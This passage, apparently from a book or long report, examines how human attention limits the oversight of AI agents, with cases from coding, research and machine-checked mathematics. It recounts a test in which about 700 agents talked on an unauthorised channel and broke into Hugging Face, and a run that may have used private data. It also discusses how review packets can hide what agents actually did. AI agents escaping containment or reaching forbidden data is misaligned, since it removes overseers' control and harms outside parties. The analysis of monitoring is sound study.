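According to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, some teams at OpenAI merged 500% more pull requests in their first three weeks with Symphony, or six times as many, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* restates it. The engineers don't give the starting numbers, the number of teams or the results for other teams. They also publish no defect rates, so readers can't tell whether the extra changes were as good as the earlier ones. Three weeks is also a short period, and some of the increase may have come from clearing a backlog of easy tickets, which a team can do only once.

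Even if every extra change was sound, someone had to accept it. An engineer who spent an hour a day on reviews before Symphony would need six hours to review six times as many changes with the same care. To stay within an hour, they would have to cut each review to a sixth of its length, for example from 15 minutes to two and a half.

Symphony makes shorter reviews possible by having agents submit proof of their work. The reviewer gets a packet that includes a video of the feature running in the real product, so a product manager or designer can judge it without reading the code. The video is good evidence that the feature exists and does roughly what the ticket asked, but it shows only the situations the agent chose to film. If the app loses an order when two people press the button at once, a video of one person pressing it won't reveal the bug.

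Symphony also increased the amount of work people ask for. They now file tickets for ideas they would never have started before, such as rewriting a server in another programming language, because starting a task takes almost none of their time. Kotliarskyi and colleagues put the time lost to a failed attempt at near zero, but people still have to review each result to decide whether to keep it. Reviewing ten experiments at ten minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes. Product managers and designers can file tickets too, so the engineers no longer control how much work arrives.

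The tickets that agents file could add more. Suppose each finished ticket leads on average to r new ones that someone approves. Then 10 original tickets grow into

10 / (1 − r)

in total. With r at 0.5 that is 20, and with r at 0.8 it is 50. At 1 or above, the list never empties, which is what the endless loop in the stress test guaranteed. At OpenAI, people decide which of the agents' suggestions go ahead, and this keeps r down. It is a real use of human judgement, but it takes attention, and the number of suggestions grows with the number of agents at work.

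The pressure to automate came mainly from the engineers themselves, and nobody in these accounts mentions a competitor. Symphony's builder says it began as a way to make teammates happier and get past the five-session limit, and found that it ended the "doom of context switching". Tired integrators therefore have a strong reason, unrelated to profit, to hand over the role.

### Davenport's case for fewer than ten

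Tom Davenport, who writes about business technology and co-authored a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that a human in the loop can ensure good behaviour only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". Beyond that, he thinks, neither one person nor a group can keep track of what the agents are doing. OpenAI's engineers responded to the same limit by automating the tracking, but Davenport would outlaw large swarms of agents.

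Davenport's main evidence is a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately, but the agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Reading 70,000 items at 20 seconds each would take one person almost 390 hours. Davenport also mentions a run of about 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem, after which OpenAI couldn't rule out that they had used a human researcher's private data.

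These examples of misbehaviour expose a gap in Symphony's design. A person who sees only the finished work packets can't tell what an agent did to produce them, and an agent that read files it shouldn't have could still produce a very good packet. Symphony's specification leaves each user to decide how tightly to confine the agents and which actions need approval, so an organisation could install it with strong limits or hardly any.

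The number ten is harder to defend. Davenport offers no measurement for it, though it falls within the range of eight to twelve vehicles that one person could handle in the missile experiments and is above the three to five sessions at OpenAI. Those limits apply to agents that each need separate attention, and the 100 robots in the swarm experiment did not. A ban based on the number of agents would stop a thousand of them from each checking one page of a manual for spelling errors, yet permit nine agents with the passwords to a hospital's systems.

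A rule about what unsupervised agents can reach would probably fit the danger better. Davenport would reply that somebody still has to watch whether the limits hold, and that the Hugging Face agents were in a test that was supposed to be contained. He cites researchers at Google DeepMind who hope that agents will monitor each other but concede that nobody has worked out how. He wants people to do the monitoring, but they have limited hours for it. OpenAI's experience with code suggests that agents can check a result against a test quite well, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would report one another for breaking out of a test.

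### Which research tasks agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August, up from less than one before June. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention.

The company updated its figures on 18 November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this time subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The sizes in the table are the time a task would take a person, and the percentages are the share of tasks agents finished without help, as EconoTimes reports them:

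| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% result as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh, since the 75% includes any task that an agent finished after one correction from a person.

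OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models aren't the only possible reason for the rise. People who have used agents for months probably also know which tasks to keep for themselves.

The demand on a researcher's attention depends more on the number of tasks that need help or fail than on the rate. Out of 100 two-to-four-hour tasks, 77 needed help or failed in March and 54 did in October, so a researcher who delegates 43% more tasks than in March has as many to deal with as before. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that running time per researcher has grown elevenfold, to 5.7 agent workdays a day. Some of that growth comes from longer tasks and from helpers that agents start, but it would be surprising if the number of tasks had risen by less than 43%. A researcher also doesn't know in advance which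 46 of the 100 will succeed, so she has to check them all unless a test can do it for her.

Spread over an eight-hour day, 5.7 agent workdays would keep fewer than six agents busy, which is within Davenport's limit. But some researchers use agents far more than the average. At list prices, the median researcher's daily agent use in October was worth $2,400, and at the 90th percentile it was worth $23,000. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers would give up some headcount for agents if a manager asked them to choose.

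OpenAI's account of what people still decide is close to Drexler's view that competition gives little reason to cede strategic decisions. According to the September report, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, but this is weak evidence that people do the planning. Plans are much shorter than programs, so an agent could do a lot of planning without writing much.

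The pause after the Hugging Face incident is better evidence that these decisions are real. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on the models it meant to release while it secured its research systems. In August it restricted its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59%. Researchers moved capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. So the restriction changed which models they worked on much more than how much work they did.

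It is less certain that the ideas will keep coming from people. A year after the three engineers started with their empty repository, researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they had sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

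## Mathematics in 2026: machine-checked proofs and capped submissions

OpenAI's researchers have to check their agents' results themselves unless a test can do it. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formally written proof, so a mathematician can know that a theorem is true without reading its proof. In 2026 AI agents used Lean to write proofs far too long for anyone to read. AI also helped people write many more ordinary papers, which still need human readers, and two institutions that receive them limited how many one person may submit.

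### How separately written proofs fit together

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. The statement sets out exactly what holds and under which conditions. The proof is code, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms, a definition or another theorem.

Suppose a team wants to prove a theorem T, and an agent sees that T follows from two smaller results (lemmas), A and B. It writes a proof of T that assumes A and B, and Lean can check that proof straight away. Two other agents then prove A and B at the same time, without seeing each other's work. The three pieces fit together because the proof of T relies only on the statements of A and B, not on their proofs. If an agent proves only a weaker version of A, say for odd numbers, Lean won't accept it in A's place.

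The conflicting programs in Tian, Hu and Du's experiment mostly worked separately but failed after merging. Lemmas can't go wrong in this way, because a lemma's statement contains everything that the rest of the proof may assume about it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents in general, which cooperate efficiently when each can treat another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers.

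韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, gives figures for a project led from Tsinghua University. To prove one theorem about groups, the system built a network of 30,298 definitions and results with 186,187 dependencies between them. Only about one in 2,500 of the roughly 459 million possible pairs had to fit together, and Lean checked those. The longest chain of dependencies was 458 levels deep. In principle, work on one level doesn't have to wait for the level below, because an agent can prove a result from the statements beneath it before anyone has proved them. If it did have to wait, the chain would be a long sequential stretch in Amdahl's sense.

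### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, a reviewer found a gap two months later, and Wiles needed a year to repair it. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days in August. It contains about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean.

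Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, credits the work to a researcher and dozens of agents. The researcher, Tianyi Peng, contributed mostly before the run. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with collaborators. DAPLab (2026), their lab at Columbia University, describes it as a tree of statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and the others can look up which pieces are ready to prove. The platform stored the state of the project, so neither the agents nor Peng had to remember it.

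During the run, Peng occasionally gave instructions about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. If Peng had tried to understand every theorem, spending half an hour on each and working six hours a day, the attention load would have been more than 220.

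The agents also reviewed one another. Before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma because it had argued through a case instead of computing it. Another agent found the counterexample before work on a proof had started. If the error had gone unnoticed, some agents would have wasted hours on the lemma, but it couldn't have ended up in the finished theorem because Lean would have rejected every attempt to prove it. At OpenAI, by contrast, a fault that the review agents miss goes into the product.

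The agents finished the last open lemma at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, and within seconds the platform, Prove2Me, marked the whole theorem as proved. When a colleague asked in the team chat whether the theorem was formalised, an agent decided to answer with a caveat, because Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements directly beneath it. Over the next two days the team recompiled everything and built it as a single project, which would have failed if any step were missing. They then ran a second, independently written checker and a tool that compares the theorem's statement with a reference version.

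The second checker was worth using because a bad proof would have to exploit faults in both programs to pass both. In the same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof of this theorem as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Martin reports that in November 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first. Automated integration worked here, unlike when OpenAI's engineer told agents to manage a to-do-list app, and the exact goal probably explains much of the difference. But the agents started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas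 from the first run, so the researchers had already divided the problem at the top level.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations of a cube that leave it looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification is a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one person would need 2,500 hours to read them. According to Scientific American, even the short version is 350 pages long. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker use the history of this proof to examine the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

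Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the start-up's staff directed dozens of agents to translate the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean in 24 days. The result has 43.1 million lines. People did more here than in the Fermat project. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and shows the initial blueprint that the staff gave the agents. Axiom doesn't report how many hours anyone worked.

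The translation into Lean exposed mistakes in the published articles that human readers had missed or never recorded. Most were minor, such as typing errors, wrong table entries or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The worst was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the proof had to take a different route, but the classification itself still holds.

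It also showed the mathematicians where to look. Thirty-four problems in 15,000 pages is about one in every 440 pages, and Axiom consulted several of the experts whose work the classification rests on. The Tsinghua system similarly stops at doubtful points as it works and hands them to a person. A proof checker detects every step that doesn't follow, so this kind of escalation misses much less than that of Waymo's cars, which request help only with problems they detect.

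### What a checked proof leaves open

No one could read the longest proofs in full. At one line a second without a pause, a person would need about 150 days to read the 13 million lines of the first Fermat proof and about 500 days to read the classification. Even the shorter Fermat proof from November would take about three weeks.

Lean can't check whether a theorem's statement expresses what people meant by it. People can easily judge this for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement is one line about whole numbers. The agents invented thousands of intermediate results and many definitions for the proof, but nobody has to trust those, because even if a definition was odd, the proof still had to get from it to the same final statement.

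The classification is harder to judge because its statement contains the whole list of 18 infinite families and 26 individual groups, each with its own definition. If someone had defined one family so loosely that it included every simple group, the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept it. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions on the list, but not the 43.1 million lines behind them.

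Theorem names can also mislead. The Fermat proof includes theorems named after Ribet, Mazur and Wiles, but the agents proved only the special cases they needed. The project's documentation warns against citing these as the general theorems.

A checked proof also doesn't give anyone an understanding of why the theorem is true. Anthropic published the Fermat proof without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. When the team asked Claude two weeks later what was wrong with the proof, it answered that it was "not readable as mathematics". About two in five theorem statements in the files repeat one from another file word for word, because the agents proved each piece in isolation. This let them work in parallel but left the proof with little shared structure for a reader to learn from.

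Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project, funded until 2029, to produce a readable formalisation of the same theorem. People review every change, and for now the project assumes some deep results from the 1980s. Buzzard praised the agents' proof and thinks such work will reduce referees' workload. But Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, has more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting and requires contributors to understand everything an AI wrote for them. The agents' proof can't yet meet that condition, so its ideas will enter the library only as fast as people can rework them.

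Design can make machine-checked mathematics easier for people to review. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* is a 16-million-line version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. It links every formal statement to the passage that mathematicians already know, so a reader can compare the two one statement at a time. This works because people wrote the explanation first, which won't be true of a proof that an AI system discovers.

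### Five papers and a video

Most mathematical papers don't come with a Lean proof, and somebody still has to decide which ones deserve attention. Osmani advises developers to start only as many agents as they can review. A conference can limit how many papers its authors submit, though not how many agents they run.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing, STOC, is one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. In its explanation of the rules for 2027, the STOC programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. It fears too many papers for meaningful discussion, more mediocre ones, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. It adopted these rules as experiments:

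- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and the organisers make every submission public.
- An author must record a video explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, and the committee expects them to disclose how.

The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without limits, and STOC's public list has 1,665. Nobody can say how many there would have been under the old rules. The cap limits submissions per author, so the total can still grow if more people submit. If each paper gets three reviews, the 99 committee members would average about 50 reviews each, compared with 24 before, although outside reviewers do some of them.

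The video may help more than the cap. STOC requires a 20-to-30-minute recording of the author, who may use AI to prepare the talk but must deliver it personally. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. So every author has to spend hours preparing, while a reviewer can spend five minutes or none. A "Claude grenade", by contrast, takes seconds to send and hours to read. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven per committee member.

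An author could still read an AI-written script aloud, and viewers can't question a recording. But signing one's name in public makes this riskier, because colleagues can ask about the paper later. Publishing the submissions also saves reviewers time, because they can use AI to check a paper without breaching confidentiality. Under STOC's call for papers, the committee may also reject a paper that is hard to follow without reconstructing its ideas, so the author again has to do the explaining.

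### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, after volunteer moderators have looked them over. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. If a ticket takes ten minutes, those alone come to 1,500 hours, the monthly work of nine or ten full-time people. Before AI, writing speed kept most authors within reasonable limits. From 1 October arXiv imposed a cap as a stopgap while it works out better tools and rules. Avasthi (2026) gives the terms: two submissions per calendar month and no more than three active at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total.

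Submissions then reached a new record of 42,000 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). October is a day longer than September, and both months averaged roughly 1,350 submissions a day, so growth may have paused, though one month isn't enough to judge.

As telescoper (2026) points out on an astronomy blog, the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Five co-authors could post ten papers a month, while a researcher working alone could post two. The STOC call for papers asks authors to post their submissions, which would take the lone researcher three months for five papers. According to the committee's explanation, however, the organisers publish the submissions instead.

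Avasthi objects that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record, when that should depend on how much science people are doing. She describes researchers who choose the questions and judge the results, and whose agents run the analyses overnight. The objection is strong, because the cap delays a third good paper and lets through two thin ones. But moderators' time already limited the archive before October, and without a cap the extra papers would probably have meant longer queues or quicker checks. Naito's argument for a fixed review budget applies here, since a cap at least makes the shortage of moderators' time visible.

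| | STOC 2027 | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Five papers per author | Two papers a month per submitter |
| Extra work for the author | A recorded talk | None |
| What it protects | The committee's discussions, and talks by people who understand their results | Moderators' time |
| Easiest way around it | A rehearsed script | Co-authors taking turns |

STOC's rules also test the author, so they could improve the average submission even if the total keeps growing. arXiv could hardly copy them, because it would have to handle 40,000 videos a month on top of the papers. A temporary cap suits an archive that only needs to keep moderation going.

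A third approach links submissions to the supply of reviewers. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, allows each author up to 25 papers in 2027, but only one of those may lack an author with the publication record needed to review. The rule targets inexperienced groups that submit a lot and can't review in return, though it will also slow down some capable newcomers.

### Work without a formal statement

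Lean can replace reading only where someone can state exactly what the result should be. Software is the closest test of this outside mathematics, because programmers can state some properties of a program exactly, such as that it never crashes with a memory error.

Suppose an agent wrote a machine-checked proof that no input can make a software library crash with a memory error. The proof would be much stronger than the tests that OpenAI's agents run, which try particular inputs. But it wouldn't show that the library does what its users want. A function meant to sort names could return them in the wrong order without causing a memory error.

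"No memory errors" means nearly the same thing for every program, so one person's understanding of it can serve many libraries. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, programs that answer only simple logical questions are so predictable that Amazon's cloud service runs them a billion times a day as part of its security controls. Narrow checks like these take the least work, while a full description of what a particular program should do takes much longer to write and to judge.

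The gain therefore depends on how short the statement is compared with the work. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement is one line and the work is 13 million. For the bicycle light launch, the manager could write a few exact rules: the price must use the current casing's cost, and no advertisement may include the word "waterproof" without a certificate on file. Software could then catch both conflicts she found by reading. She couldn't write a rule for whether to wait three weeks for the certificate, because she would have to make that decision first.
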